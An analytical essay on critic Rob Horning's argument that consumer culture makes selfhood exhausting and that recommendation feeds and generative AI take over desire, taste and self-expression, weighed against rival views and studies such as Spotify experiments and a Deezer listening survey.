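# Rob Horning on how generative AI takes over taste, desire and self-expression

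## Horning's view of consumerism and the self

Rob Horning is a critic who writes about media, technology and consumer culture. The New Inquiry, an online magazine of essays and criticism, listed Horning as its executive editor and the author of the blog Marginal Utility, named after the economists' term for the extra satisfaction from one more unit of a good. Horning was also an editor at Real Life, a magazine about living with technology, and now writes the newsletter Internal Exile, which has 359 issues according to the newsletter directory Reletter.

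Horning first criticized brands and shopping, then social media profiles, and later generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or music on request from patterns learned in existing work. His underlying claim has changed much less. He thinks that having a self in a consumer society is work, that this work wears people out, and that much new media technology appeals to them because it promises to do the work for them.

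Some years ago, someone programmed a crude version of the product, a Twitter account called Rob Horning Bot that used Horning's picture and remixed text from thousands of Horning's tweets. Most of its output was word salad, but Horning recalled in *Bot Feelings* that some of it was good enough to envy.

### The argument in five steps

Horning usually starts an essay from a book or a news story and develops one part of the argument at a time. Put in order, which is a reconstruction, the parts run like this:

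1. Under consumerism, a way of life in which people find freedom and identity chiefly by choosing and buying things, everyone has to keep producing a distinctive self and showing it to others. This is tiring, and it never ends.
2. Personalization, the fitting of content to a person by a system that uses data about them, takes over desire. In *Preemptive personalization*, which The New Inquiry published in 2014, Horning used that phrase for systems that act before the person has wanted anything.
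3. Generated images, video and music take over taste, the ability to judge what is worth attention and why, which people form over time and in company. In *The songs remain the same* Horning imagines software that composes songs from a listener's browsing habits, so that the music fits the listener's tastes while fitting the listener to social norms.
4. Chatbots and writing tools take over self-expression. Horning means by this the work of making an identity visible to others, which is a social demand more than the release of an inner truth. Horning (2024), in *Reciprocal human investment*, argues that these tools make all communication look like a chore, and a later newsletter post describes chatbots as a risk-free imitation of company.
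5. The relief costs people the skill. Critics of automation call this deskilling: when a machine takes over an activity, people lose the ability that the activity trained. Horning expects it to happen to wanting, judging and speaking, and in *The reified mind* goes as far as to suggest that people may one day be unable to put a desire into words.

The word "reified" in that last title refers to reification, the treatment of human relations and activities as if they were fixed things. This idea underlies the whole argument. The term comes from Georg Lukács, a Hungarian Marxist philosopher, who followed Marx in describing a commodity as a relation between people that has taken on the character of a thing. A coat seems to have a price the way it has a colour, although the price depends on what many people do for one another. Horning applies this to language. People work out what words mean by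 using them with each other, and a language model then reproduces the words as finished goods, with no speaker attached. A social media profile reifies a person in a similar way.

Horning thinks people are fairly willing to hand over their desires and opinions. His argument depends heavily on its first step, the claim that selfhood is a burden. Without that burden, people would have no obvious motive to give these up, and the rest of the argument would describe products that companies push on an unwilling public.

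### Why choosing things turns into work

*Ego depleted*, a November 2013 Marginal Utility post that revises some older notes, contains the plainest account of the burden. "Choosing among things, in a consumer society, is what allows us to feel autonomous," Horning writes, and it is also how people express or even discover their individuality. Nobody tells people how to spend their money, so spending it feels like freedom. Combining purchases in unlikely ways feels like originality, which matters because it has replaced older ways of making a life count, such as being true to one's station or to God's plan.

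In an economy that has to grow, people learn that more is better. They apply the lesson to themselves, so the more choices they make and broadcast, the more of a recognized identity they have. Public policy then has a simple task, which Horning describes as providing higher incomes, more stores, and reliable media for showing off purchases.

In the Dutch art magazine Metropolis M, Horning draws on the French theorist Jean Baudrillard to distinguish consumption, which is using up objects, from consumerism, which is handling what objects signify. Digesting a meal is consumption, while the branding that makes the meal a statement about the diner is consumerism. Only consumerism can produce an identity or fail to produce one.

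In *Preemptive personalization* Horning calls it "mandatory" to have a robust self to express, because people without one risk becoming "economic leftovers". The pressure comes partly from competition for attention on social media and partly from a wider habit of treating one's life as a business. Once everybody is trying to stand out, a company can sell the opposite, as Horning illustrates with the clothing chain Gap's "Dress Normal" advertising campaign.

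In *Sick of Myself*, published in Real Life, Horning writes that identity used to come with a person's birthplace, class, sex and religion. Industrialization and mass media loosened those categories, and identity became a project. "You could now fail to become someone," he writes. He quotes the French sociologist Alain Ehrenberg, who linked the rise of depression to the same change and described the depressed person as tired of having to become himself. Horning adds that people who are not depressed may be tired of it too.

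That is plausible, but Horning does not try to prove it. The essay introduces the history as a "common story", and Ehrenberg's remark is an interpretation of why a diagnosis spread, not a measure of how many people find selfhood exhausting. A reader who enjoys buying clothes could reasonably ask for evidence. Better support comes from the anxiety people feel in ordinary shopping, which Horning wrote about well before social media became the main target. The Dish's *Shopping For The Self* (2009) reproduced a passage in which Horning argued that when people think of their identity as something they express through purchases, being unable to choose among too many options feels like being "destroyed as a person". Horning conceded that it is foolish to base an identity on such stuff, but said that knowing this does not make the fear go away.

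Other writers find less to regret in the same behaviour. The sociologists Johnston, Cairns and Baumann point out that people use a Coach bag or a pair of Air Jordans to express what is unique about them, yet want these things because many other people want them. On this view, shopping for a self is already a way of joining a group, so it is less lonely than Horning makes it sound. *Towards a consumerist critique of capitalism* goes further and defends consumer culture on socialist grounds. It argues that consumption fosters a creative and connected individuality, while unequal and exploitative relations of production limit the liberty that consumerism inspires. If that is right, the remedy for the weariness is to change work and pay, and people could go on choosing goods as they do now. Horning would accept much of the complaint about capitalism, but he and the paper disagree over whether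 the individuality people build out of goods is a real gain that employers then exploit, or was part of capitalism from the start.

### Exhaustion as a form of control

The title of *Ego depleted* refers to ego depletion, the psychological theory that self-control and decision-making draw on a limited mental resource, so people make worse choices after making many. Horning took the idea from John Tierney's 2011 New York Times article on "decision fatigue". The article described experiments by Stanford professor Jonathan Levav in which tired buyers of tailored suits and new cars were easier to influence.

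Horning concludes that trying to build a coherent identity through consumer choices is self-defeating. As people make more and more choices, they tire and choose more automatically, and their identity becomes less coherent. They take what is convenient instead of what they think reflects the truth about them. Convenience makes the problem worse, because a choice made without friction no longer expresses anything about the person who made it.

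Horning also draws a political conclusion, that consumerism is "a control strategy based on exhaustion, not fulfillment". Customization menus and endless options wear down people's resistance until they behave in fairly uniform and predictable ways. Social media add to the exhaustion because every post and invitation to respond requires another small decision about how to manage a relationship that might otherwise have been restful.

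This is the weakest part of the 2013 essay. The evidence for ego depletion has weakened since then: a large preregistered test across many laboratories, published by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues in 2021, found an effect close to zero. Horning also moves from claiming that overload makes people easier to manage to claiming that it is a deliberate strategy, but his only evidence about anyone's intentions is a passing remark about airlines charging passengers many small fees. His wider argument requires only that people find constant choosing tedious and accept help with it when offered, which could be true even if mental energy doesn't run out.

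### "Social Media Is Not Self-Expression"

A year later, Horning approached the same problem through expression in *Social Media Is Not Self-Expression*, published in The New Inquiry in November 2014. The first of its four parts concerns "subjectivation", a term in social theory for the process by which someone becomes a person with a settled identity. Horning describes this process as training in compliance, rather than the growth most people take it to be. The individual accepts a set of social codes and gets a feeling of inner coherence in return. "Becoming yourself is not a growth process but a surrender of possibilities," he writes, and people learn to be embarrassed by the possibilities they gave up. He grants that the coherence has some value, since it frees people for a while from doubts about their own existence.

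A society can therefore keep order by encouraging self-expression. People who work on a consistent personal brand limit and discipline themselves, so nobody else has to. Social platforms fit this well because they give everyone the same formats for self-expression, with incentives built in.

The second part describes the process in creative work. The writer Michael Barthel had jokingly contrasted himself with the musician PJ Harvey, who could shut herself away in a seaside restaurant and come out with a masterpiece, while he needed someone to "like" his doctored picture of Kanye West in a balloon chair. Horning argues that a person who makes things to get a response will make whatever gets one, which tends to be something new, sexy or confessional. The platform then splits the results into separate items with a number under each. The person checks the numbers, tries to beat them with the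 next post, and mistakes the improvement for self-knowledge. Horning asks whether Harvey would ever have finished the album *Rid of Me* if she had been posting the demos on Myspace as she made them.

The loop produces anxiety because people want reassurance that they exist and belong, but get a judgment of their latest post instead. Their worry narrows to that post and starts again with the next one. Horning's alternative is deep concentration away from an audience, in which a person accepts being unfinished. He admits that the contrast between this and seeking attention is shaky. Plenty of artists have done great work purely to get attention, and if people form their inner lives in a social world that existed before them, perhaps nothing is truly "inner-directed".

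The third part discusses quitting the internet through the case of Paul Miller, a journalist who spent a year offline and wrote about it for The Verge in 2013. Miller hoped to find meaning offline, but after the initial shock he felt the same vague discontent as before and was lonelier. Horning argues that social media have changed how all people relate to one another, including those who never log on. Someone who quits has to work harder to avoid a meme than a user does to let it pass.

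Miller decided that his problems had been his own fault. Horning rejects this as too neat, and too useful to anyone who would like people to blame themselves. He writes, "The internet is not the problem; capitalism is the problem." But one man's year offline cannot establish that. Miller's experience suggests that the internet was not the only cause of his unhappiness. It is consistent with Horning's explanation, but equally with Miller's, and with the possibility that he was lonely because he had cut off most of his social contacts. His experience is also hard to reconcile with the praise of isolation a few paragraphs earlier. The two are compatible only if keeping a piece of work from an audience for a while is different from withdrawing from other people, and Horning leaves the reader to draw that distinction.

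### Whether AI has an authentic self to damage

One could object that if becoming oneself is a kind of obedience, and the "inner truth" that people try to express "probably doesn't exist anyway", as Horning had written two months earlier, then a machine that takes over their wanting and talking has nothing authentic to harm. It might even make them better off by freeing them from that obedience.

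Horning replies in the short fourth part of the 2014 essay, where he rejects the contrast between a real offline self and a false online one. The problem, for him, is that the self companies compute from people's data does not match their active effort to be someone, online and offline at once, for the sake of others they have real ties to. He wants "transindividuality" instead, a way of being social that does not come at the expense of being an individual. On this account, being a person is something people do together, and a system can damage that even if there is no inner core for it to reach.

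In *No Life Stories*, a New Inquiry essay from July 2014, Horning argues that nobody can establish an identity just by declaring it; a person has to work it out with others before it counts for anything. Other people see things about us that we have missed, and when they say so, we have to give up some favourite ideas about ourselves. A data profile gives us a self to look at without this negotiation. In *Authenticity as a Service*, Horning similarly argues that authenticity is circular when stated alone (I am who I am) and that people can experience it only through their dealings with others.

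Like Horning, *The Intercepted Self* (2025), a philosophical paper on generative AI, starts from a self that exists in relations. It divides this self into three spheres: what a person makes or initiates, the contexts they act in, and their relation to themselves. The paper examines how general-purpose generative AI, AI assistants and companion chatbots affect these spheres in turn. One can therefore ask how such systems affect a self without first deciding whether there is a true self underneath.

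Horning gives transindividuality a single paragraph, and its practical advice, to use social media "to better balance the multitudes within", is hard to act on. He is also inconsistent about whether losing a self is bad. In 2013 he treats the craving for convenience, a longing "to be no one in particular", as a symptom of exhaustion, but in 2014 he says the best way to be yourself is to "not be anybody in particular" and presents this as the cure. Horning never quite explains how to tell the two conditions apart, though presumably a person absorbed in making something is in a different state from one who has given up deciding.

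Horning says in *Preemptive personalization* that self-knowledge probably means admitting how generic our wants are and how much we owe them to the groups we belong to. But he distinguishes between getting desires from friends and getting them from a recommendation system. Friends come with obligations, because what we do has consequences for them that we have to notice and respect, whereas a self supplied by an algorithm lets us forget that we depend on anyone. On this view, a borrowed taste or a secondhand opinion is no loss as long as it came from someone we have obligations to.

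## How personalized media take over desire

In 2014 the critic Nicholas Carr's forthcoming book on the ethical dangers of automation, *The Glass Cage*, prompted Horning to read George Orwell's *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937). Orwell argues at length against the idea that progress means convenience. In the resulting essay, *Preemptive personalization*, Horning extends this argument to machines that form our desires for us, a job Orwell never thought of machines doing.

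Orwell complained that mechanical progress makes life "safe and soft" and treats a human being as "a kind of walking stomach". He thought that if machines do everything for us except eat, sleep and breathe, we end up as something like a brain in a bottle. He also saw no way to opt out, since people who condemn the machine keep using it. Horning accepts that effort is part of what makes a life one's own, and writes in The New Inquiry that "the effort to be a self is its own end."

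Horning disagrees with Orwell about economics. Orwell associated automation with socialism and expected the profit motive to slow it down, because firms shelve unprofitable inventions. Horning thinks this assumes a fixed stock of needs, which machines satisfy with less and less labour. He argues that in practice, firms seeking profit create new wants and sell disposability as convenience. He also finds Orwell "downright reactionary" about laziness, and unable to imagine that anyone could find shopping a rewarding effort. The machines Orwell described plainly took away the chance to create, whereas phones and social platforms come with a promise of more self-expression, so their users have less reason to notice a loss.

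Horning quotes Orwell's list of things that nobody would demand in a healthy world, which includes aspirins, telephones and daily newspapers alongside machine guns. Aspirin now looks harmless, which should make readers cautious about such lists, but Horning doesn't ask whether his own targets might one day look harmless too.

### Three stages of deskilling

Horning divides the history of automation into three stages. Technology first deskilled work, turning craft workers into people who monitor machines. It then deskilled consumption, so that people came to prefer tinned food to fresher alternatives. Now data collection and algorithms are deskilling self-reflection and the formation of desire. His examples are Facebook and Google, which were already customizing what users saw without any input from them. "Desire is hard," he writes, sarcastically thanking the engineers for sparing him the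 trouble.

He presents this only as a case that "one might make", and spends only a few sentences on it. *I Write the Songs*, a 2020 essay in Real Life on TikTok and Spotify, gives more of the reasoning. It draws on the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that capitalism deskilled workers in the nineteenth century and consumers in the twentieth. In his account, manufacturers sell products that replace what people used to know how to do. Microwave meals replace the knowledge of how to cook, for instance, and video games replace a child's knowledge of how to play.

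The third stage is harder to pin down because it is not obvious what skill wanting requires, and neither essay lists its parts. The one in Real Life mentions the effort of bringing a desire into sharper focus, and points out that a listener can play the same album repeatedly and enjoy it more each time. The skill seems to consist of noticing that something is missing, guessing what would supply it, trying that, and learning from a wrong guess. Practice probably helps. But Horning gives no evidence that people who use feeds get worse at it, and his own earlier stage shows that deskilling can bring benefits as well as losses. Tinned food may have left households knowing less about cooking, but it also gave whoever did the cooking more time to develop other desires.

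### Why consumerism needs the help

The Real Life essay also explains why an economy would push people in this direction. Companies profit only if somebody wants what they produce, and people's basic needs are met long before companies stop producing. Consumers therefore have to keep wanting more, which adds to the work of having a self, and they welcome systems that "do our desiring for us".

On this view, AI extends consumerism. Shops and brands supplied goods and advertising tried to make people want them, while a recommendation feed supplies both the goods and the desire for them. Horning made a similar argument about ChatGPT ten years after the Orwell essay. Many people feared that automated text would flood their inboxes and search results, and he replied that advertisers had already inundated them with unwanted messages.

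### From data to a "unique" self

In Horning's brief account of preemptive personalization, an algorithm takes in a person's data and "spits out a statistically unique self", which the person then enjoys as a delicacy. It is odd that this self should feel unique, because companies build their profiles from categories that many people share.

In *Prescience and Integrity in The Panoptic Sort*, the communication scholar Joseph Turow (2022) defines personalization in marketing as fitting a message to the combination of segments that an advertiser thinks make up a particular individual. His example is a woman who walks past the diapers in a supermarket with the store's app open on her phone. A sensor in the aisle alerts the company's computers, the software checks her age, family size and past purchases and infers that she has a newborn, and her phone receives a deep discount on a large box of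 Pampers. Thousands of other shoppers belong to each of her segments, but perhaps none belongs to all of them, so her profile can be unique even though every part of it is generic. Thirty-three yes-or-no categories allow about 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people on Earth.

A music feed works in a similar way. Suppose a listener named Ana opens a streaming app with nothing particular in mind. The company already has a record of what she has played, skipped and repeated, including forty plays of one quiet piano track. In *The Work of Wanting*, the newsletter writer anotherpanacea points out that software can't tell whether someone has a song on repeat because they love it, because it calms a baby, or because they left it playing in an empty room. The company still adds the forty plays to Ana's profile as a taste.

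Next, the software looks for listeners whose histories overlap with hers, a method called collaborative filtering. Many of them also listen to a Brazilian guitarist Ana has never heard of, so the software puts the guitarist near the top of a playlist with her name on it. She listens to the end. The company counts this as a success and sends her more of the same, and by Friday she is telling people she is into Brazilian guitar.

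Ana did not want this music before it arrived, and now she does. According to the Real Life essay, algorithmic discovery "aims to produce a desire that you can recognize as your own". Her first relief is from the effort of working out what she was in the mood for, and from the risk of spending a dull half hour finding out.

The second relief, which Horning considers more insidious, is from other people. The same essay quotes the musicologist Eric Drott, who recalls the record-shop clerks, local enthusiasts and older siblings who used to tell people what to listen to. If Ana's brother had recommended the guitarist, he would have asked her what she thought, and she would have had to consider his feelings. She doesn't have to do that with the playlist. Yet she depends on other people as much as ever, since the guitarist reached her only because thousands of strangers, whom she never sees, had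 listened to him.

This second point is the best in Horning's essay. He says that an automated self "masks" the part other people play in making us who we are. Collaborative filtering does this when it uses other people's behaviour to produce a result and presents that result as being about one person. Horning adds that this flattery is useful to the platform, because the wish to be unique gets people to post, gives companies an excuse to watch them more closely, and makes a filter bubble (a feed narrowed to what someone already responds to) feel like a compliment.

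### Shame as a rival explanation

Horning attributes the appeal of all this to the pressure to have a distinctive self. Luara Karlson-Carp reaches a similar diagnosis through psychoanalysis in *Prosthetic Desirer*, an essay in the Sydney Review of Books. The essay starts from the critic Andrea Long Chu's book *Females* (2019), which provocatively defines being female as wanting someone else to do your desiring for you, and applies this definition to everyone. Karlson-Carp argues that algorithmic technology treats all its users as female in this sense. They want different products, but the technology treats their way of wanting as the same.

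One example is an advertisement for an AI assistant that will put a listless young woman's morning tasks in order, from brushing her teeth to making breakfast. Karlson-Carp recognizes the paralysis but explains it differently, as something that comes with hangovers and above all with periods when it is unbearable to be seen wanting things and having failed to get them. A schedule from an app does nothing about that shame and makes it seem unimportant.

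The essay draws on the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan for a history similar to the one in Horning's *Sick of Myself*, in which people lost their fixed places in society and had to build their own identities. But Karlson-Carp thinks AI offers something no commodity could, the fantasy of another being that wants things on your behalf. The essay concludes that "without desire, we bear no responsibility," because if the machine does the wanting, its user cannot be blamed for what that wanting does to the world.

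Karlson-Carp does not mention Horning, and their ideas may overlap because of shared reading, since both *Prosthetic Desirer* and *I Write the Songs* mention Stiegler. The two explanations have different implications for a society where nobody competed to be original. Horning says that preemptive personalization is seductive "only because" of that competition, so its appeal should fade there. If Karlson-Carp is right, the appeal would last as long as people found it shameful or frightening to want things in front of others. Both writers rely mostly on introspection and a few well-chosen anecdotes. Still, because people don't brush their teeth to be original, shame seems to explain the assistant in the advertisement better.

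### The case that personalization gives people more choice

Daniel Castro (2026) makes the opposing case in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank of which he is president. He borrows Herbert Simon's idea that a wealth of information creates a scarcity of attention. Nobody can compare all the tens of thousands of titles in a streaming catalogue or the hundreds of millions of products in an online marketplace, so Castro argues that formal freedom to choose among them is worth little without help. That help gives people what he calls "practical autonomy", and he stresses that they can always refuse a recommendation, as a driver can ignore a navigation app's route.

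Castro's history of the technology is similar to Horning's. In the 1990s people customized their own homepages and ringtones. Then companies began to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Horning objected to this change, whereas Castro regards it as a sensible response to abundance. Castro expects AI assistants that remember past conversations and can read a user's email and calendar to take it further.

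ITIF's *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Uber among the donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Castro's report praises Uber's policy on personalized prices. His argument should be judged on its merits regardless of who funds it, but his figures need careful reading. He reports that recommendations generated roughly 30 percent of page views on Amazon, and more than 80 percent of viewing on Netflix by 2016. These figures are old, and they don't measure whether people would have picked the same film anyway or were glad they watched it, only how a purchase or a viewing began. Castro also observes that people tell pollsters they worry about their data but keep using and paying for personalized services. Horning would predict the same behaviour from people who are tired of choosing.

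The navigation app example shows where the two disagree. A driver has a destination before the app suggests a route, so the app serves an existing purpose, whereas Ana had no such purpose. The Real Life essay describes Netflix and TikTok as places to turn "when you want to want something", and the freedom to override a suggestion is worth less to someone with nothing else in mind. Castro is convincing about maps, saved addresses and searches for a particular product, but he says much less about feeds that people open to find out what they want.

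*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) challenges the usual justification for recommendation systems, that they make users better off by estimating and satisfying their preferences. According to the paper's title, such systems lack a coherent normative foundation. Horning's argument suggests that if a feed helped create a preference, satisfying it is poor evidence that the feed did the person any good. Castro proposes regulating harmful outcomes such as fraud and leaving memory and inference alone, but this would not address the problem, because nobody has deceived Ana or taken her money.

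### How new this is

Sellers have long sized up individual customers. Turow traces the practice back to ancient times in *The Problem with Personalization* (June 2026). In an earlier interview with the Annenberg School for Communication, *Privacy in the Era of Big Data*, he explained that until the middle of the nineteenth century American peddlers and shopkeepers knew their customers and charged each of them whatever they could get away with. Uniform posted prices became the norm only later in the century. The mass market that Horning describes in his second stage therefore interrupted a much older practice of treating customers individually.

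In *A Chilling Conversation*, an article introducing an interview with Turow, Wolfbridge (2026) grants that a medieval peddler may also have tracked people's habits, but sees the danger in the scale and ferocity of modern tracking. Scale matters to Horning's argument too, for a different reason. A peddler came only now and then, and between visits people had to form their own wants. A feed is available in every idle moment, including those in which a want might have formed. The peddler's customers could also see him watching them, and they could haggle with him.

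Turow worries mostly about unequal treatment and the loss of a shared social reality. Some of the harm he describes can occur without changing anyone's desires, as when a company gives better offers to customers it considers more valuable. Horning's claim is about people's desires, and history alone can't show whether it is true.

### What experiments have found

The Real Life essay makes the strongest version of the claim, that algorithms instil new wants rather than reflect existing ones. Experiments partly support this. For *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), David Holtz, Ben Carterette, Praveen Chandar and colleagues ran a randomized trial on about 900,000 Spotify users in seventeen countries. One group received podcast recommendations based on each person's music listening. The other received podcasts that were popular with people of similar demographics. Personalization increased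 podcast streams by about 29 percent and reduced the variety of podcasts that the average user played by about 11.5 percent. Across all users, variety rose by about 6 percent. Each person's listening became narrower and less like other people's, which is roughly what Horning means by a bubble that flatters and isolates. The recommendations also affected what people streamed in parts of the app that the experiment had not changed.

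But the comparison group also got recommendations, so the trial shows what personalization adds to a list of popular podcasts, not what people would have chosen without a list. Streaming a podcast also isn't the same as wanting it. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, Gediminas Adomavicius, Jesse Bockstedt, Shawn Curley and colleagues (2018) came closer to measuring desire. They showed people randomly assigned recommendation ratings for songs, and these ratings changed how much people were willing to pay, even though the ratings contained no information about their taste.

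None of this amounts to deskilling. Another Spotify study from 2020, by Ashton Anderson, Lucas Maystre, Ian Anderson and colleagues, found that listening through recommendations was associated with less variety. It also found that users whose listening became more varied over time made that change by relying less on recommendations and choosing more for themselves, so they, at least, had kept the ability to choose.

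### What an algorithm changes if desire was always social

Horning grants that people have always picked up desires from one another, so his objection must be to how Ana acquired her taste for Brazilian guitar, not to the fact that it came from outside her.

A friend offers the chance to argue, as well as the obligations that Horning values. The New Atlantis' *Hell Is Ourselves* describes Hegel's idea that people become conscious of themselves through the way others see them, and calls personalizing algorithms a "startling twist" on it. If Ana's brother tells her that she only likes sad music, she can say he is wrong, and one of them may change their mind. When the app chooses a track for her, she can skip it, which adds to the app's record of her, but she can't ask what the choice implied about her or correct it by explaining herself.

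Horning makes the older arrangement sound kinder than it often was. Siblings and record-shop clerks can be scornful, and a teenager in a small town may know nobody who shares an interest or would even tolerate it. A feed might show that teenager something no one nearby would have recommended. Relief from other people then makes the desire possible, and the teenager may later meet new people through it.

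Many people also share what they find. Someone who sends a friend a song from a playlist has let software do the searching, but the friend still has to respond, and the two may argue about the song. Horning's account fits best when listeners keep what they find to themselves. The philosopher Günther Anders was already worried about such solitary audiences in 1956, when he wrote that conditioning works best on people individually, alone at home, and disguised as "fun".

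## How generated images, video and music take over taste

Every track on Ana's playlist existed before the software chose it. A musician had recorded it without knowing she existed, and she was free to dislike it. With generative AI, a company no longer needs that musician. It can make the item as well as choose who gets it, and can model it on what people have already accepted.

### From search to prompt

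Horning (2024), in *Dialectic of simulation*, applies this to images. The journalist Emanuel Maiberg had reported in 404 Media, a technology news site, that Google image searches were returning many generated images. Horning goes further and describes what could happen if a search engine treated the search itself as a prompt.

Suppose someone searches for a cottage in the snow. An ordinary search engine looks through pictures that people have put online for their own reasons, such as selling the cottage. The engine Horning describes generates several new pictures instead. The company stores the one people click most and shows it to the next person who types something similar, whose click adds to the ranking. Over time, the most popular searches have the most stored pictures to draw on, all generated and ranked by earlier clicks.

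Maiberg's finding was less dramatic, since a generated picture can appear in search results without Google having made it. Horning also says the blurring of searches and prompts is deliberate, but his argument doesn't need this claim about motives. He mainly argues that a request for information has become a request for a simulation, as if simulations were purer information and real things only "contingent and imperfect examples".

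Horning is writing mostly about archives here, but the loop also affects taste. A photograph of a real cottage may show a bin outside, or a badly built porch that turns out to be the best thing about the place. People who look through forty such photographs learn what they like, partly by noticing what annoys them. They learn less from the loop's images, because earlier users' clicks have already filtered out whatever put people off. Stock-photo agencies, however, were selling pictures of spotless cottages long before image generators existed.

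### Watching that feels like doing

In another 2024 post, Horning explained why people who receive only well-tested pictures might feel powerful rather than bored or managed. Belshaw's *TikTok as spectacle* quotes a long extract, which draws mainly on Guy Debord, the French theorist who used the name "spectacle" for a society in which people relate to life and to one another through images they watch.

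Debord thought that people in such a society passively accept an everyday reality they had no part in making, and turn to "magical devices" to maintain the illusion that they are reacting to it. Horning suggests that TikTok is one of these devices. Viewers only have to flick a thumb to get a new clip, usually one that suits them, so their passivity feels like "a kind of perfected agency". The Metropolitan Review's *Stop the Stream* quotes Horning's related remark that algorithmic feeds "make digital switching seem like the only kind of activity."

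According to Belshaw, the post then applies this to language models such as GPT-4o, which give users a semblance of doing something, whereas TikTok users just watch. Someone who requests a sad song about their dog has chosen the subject and the mood, which is more than they would do by scrolling. The model generates the tune, the tempo and nearly all the words, but the person may still feel that they wrote a song.

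The "ideal user", a term Horning doesn't use, is the person these systems suit best. This person accepts whatever appears, judges it only by whether to continue, and feels in control throughout. Someone who wants one particular photograph from 1974 and will accept no substitute is much harder to serve. Most people are probably ideal users for part of the day, though nobody is one all day.

Debord's theory makes this difficult to test, because viewers confirm the theory whether they complain of feeling passive or feel perfectly free. A test needs evidence other than feelings, such as whether people who watch a lot of generated clips can still explain why one is better than another.

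### Art that no description exhausts

Horning's *Empire of the senseless* suggests what the ideal user misses. It begins with a social media quarrel between an influencer and an art critic, and Horning asks what critics want serious art to do if it isn't supposed to make money or comfort anyone. Belshaw's *Serious art, influencers, and AI* reproduces one of the answers, which Horning derives from the philosopher J.M. Bernstein.

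On this answer, art keeps open a gap between what people experience and what they can put into words. If a description could capture something completely, a mechanical process could determine it, and it wouldn't be free. A description of a real artwork always leaves something out. The critic therefore "succeeds by failing," because working harder at describing a painting makes it clearer that the description will never be finished.

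A generated picture starts from a written description and succeeds if it matches. It is less different from Bernstein's artwork than it seems, because the generated cottage contains many details that the prompt left out, such as the snow on a gatepost, and a patient viewer could describe them for hours. Bernstein's defender would have to say that these details don't deserve attention because nobody meant anything by them. But photographers also capture things they never noticed, and critics write about those.

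Belshaw raises a different difficulty. Some studies have found that an artist's reputation depends heavily on social connections and standing. If so, a work may seem inexhaustible partly because influential people keep talking about it. Most of what people watched and listened to before generative AI would also fail Bernstein's test. The test is more useful as a description of the habit of staying with something one can't yet explain. Feeds give viewers little practice at this, whether people or AI made the clips.

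### Who wants slop?

Slop is generated content made cheaply and in bulk, with little care for whether anyone wants it. Horning begins *There are too many waterfalls here* by arguing that the primary purpose of slop videos is to advertise AI companies. The post appears to date from the autumn of 2025, because Reletter lists it about a month before *The songs remain the same*, his post on AI music, which discusses a survey that the French streaming service Deezer published on 12 November 2025.

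If Horning is right about the videos, we can't infer much about public taste from how many there are. An advertisement for a model has to show what the model can do, and it can do that even if viewers don't much enjoy the waterfalls. In music, too, supply seems to have run far ahead of demand. Deezer (2025) reported receiving about 50,000 fully generated tracks a day, 34 percent of everything uploaded. They accounted for only about 0.5 percent of streams, and up to 70 percent of those streams were fraudulent, so real listening to AI music may have been as little as 0.15 percent of the total. By July 2026, generated uploads had reached 90,000 a day, more than half of all new music on the service, according to BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*.

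However, Deezer excludes these tracks from its recommendations, and the ideal user takes what the feed supplies. The low share therefore shows that few people look for AI music, but not how many would skip it if it came on.

### What the Deezer listening test measured

*The songs remain the same* opens with the most famous result of a survey by the polling company Ipsos, that 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI music from human music. Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in eight countries between 6 and 10 October 2025. Each person heard three tracks, two generated and one human, and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated.

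Deezer's release leaves out the scoring rule, which O'Brien reports in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for The Verge. Anyone who got even one track wrong counted as a failure, so a person with two right answers out of three was put in the same 97 percent as a person with none.

Someone who tosses a coin for each track gets all three right 12.5 percent of the time. Only 3 percent of the 9,000 listeners did, so they weren't guessing at random. They may just have assumed that the music was made by people. A listener who hears no difference, and calls each track human four times out of five, will get all three right with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 3 percent. That would account for the whole result, although a "don't know" button could also have lowered the score, and Deezer doesn't say whether there was one.

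O'Brien played the same three tracks to ten people. One person labelled all three correctly, and the group labelled 43 percent of the individual tracks correctly. Several said afterwards that one song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that they suspected a trick and called it real. Their answers were marked wrong even though they had heard the difference.

A better design plays two songs and asks which one is AI, so assuming everything is human doesn't affect the score. Scientific American's *Can AI Music Ever Feel Human?* describes a study that did this with songs from the music generator Suno. Listeners were right 53 percent of the time, barely above chance, but 66 percent of the time when the two songs were similar in style. People can apparently hear some difference, though Suno had released a more advanced model by the time the study appeared.

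People can care who made a song even if they can't tell whether it was AI. A man who can't spot a forged letter from his mother still cares whether she wrote it. In the Deezer survey, 80 percent wanted labels on fully generated music, and 45 percent of streaming users wanted to filter it out. Deezer has an interest in these answers because it promotes itself as the service that detects and labels AI music, and people can say they want labels without giving anything up. Two thirds of the streaming users also said they would listen at least once out of curiosity. But Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that listeners have since been cooling on AI music, according to the data company Luminate. Luminate didn't ask them why. One suggestion is that they are influenced by musicians such as SZA, who says she feels "at war" with AI.

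Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote the Scientific American article, had Suno produce a sixties-style protest song and doubted he could have told it apart from a human-made one in a café. But he notices Buffalo Springfield's "For What It's Worth" whenever he hears it, because his stepfather taught him to play it. This is close to what Horning means by taste, because Béchard's judgment is about more than the sound and he formed it with his stepfather.

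### The New York Times poll

In March 2026 The New York Times gave its readers a similar test for prose. According to Leddy's *AI or Humans?* (2026), the Times had Anthropic's model Claude choose pieces of strong writing and then write its own version of each. Readers saw five pairs and had to choose the passage they liked better in each, "regardless of how it may have been written".

*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* reports that readers were close to evenly split on four of the five pairs. The human version got 50 percent of the votes for Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, 51 percent for the fantasy novel *A Wizard of Earthsea*, 52 percent for Elizabeth Bishop's poem "The Fish" and 56 percent for Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*. It lost only for a popular-science passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, where it got 35 percent, and that result pulled the average for the humans just below half.

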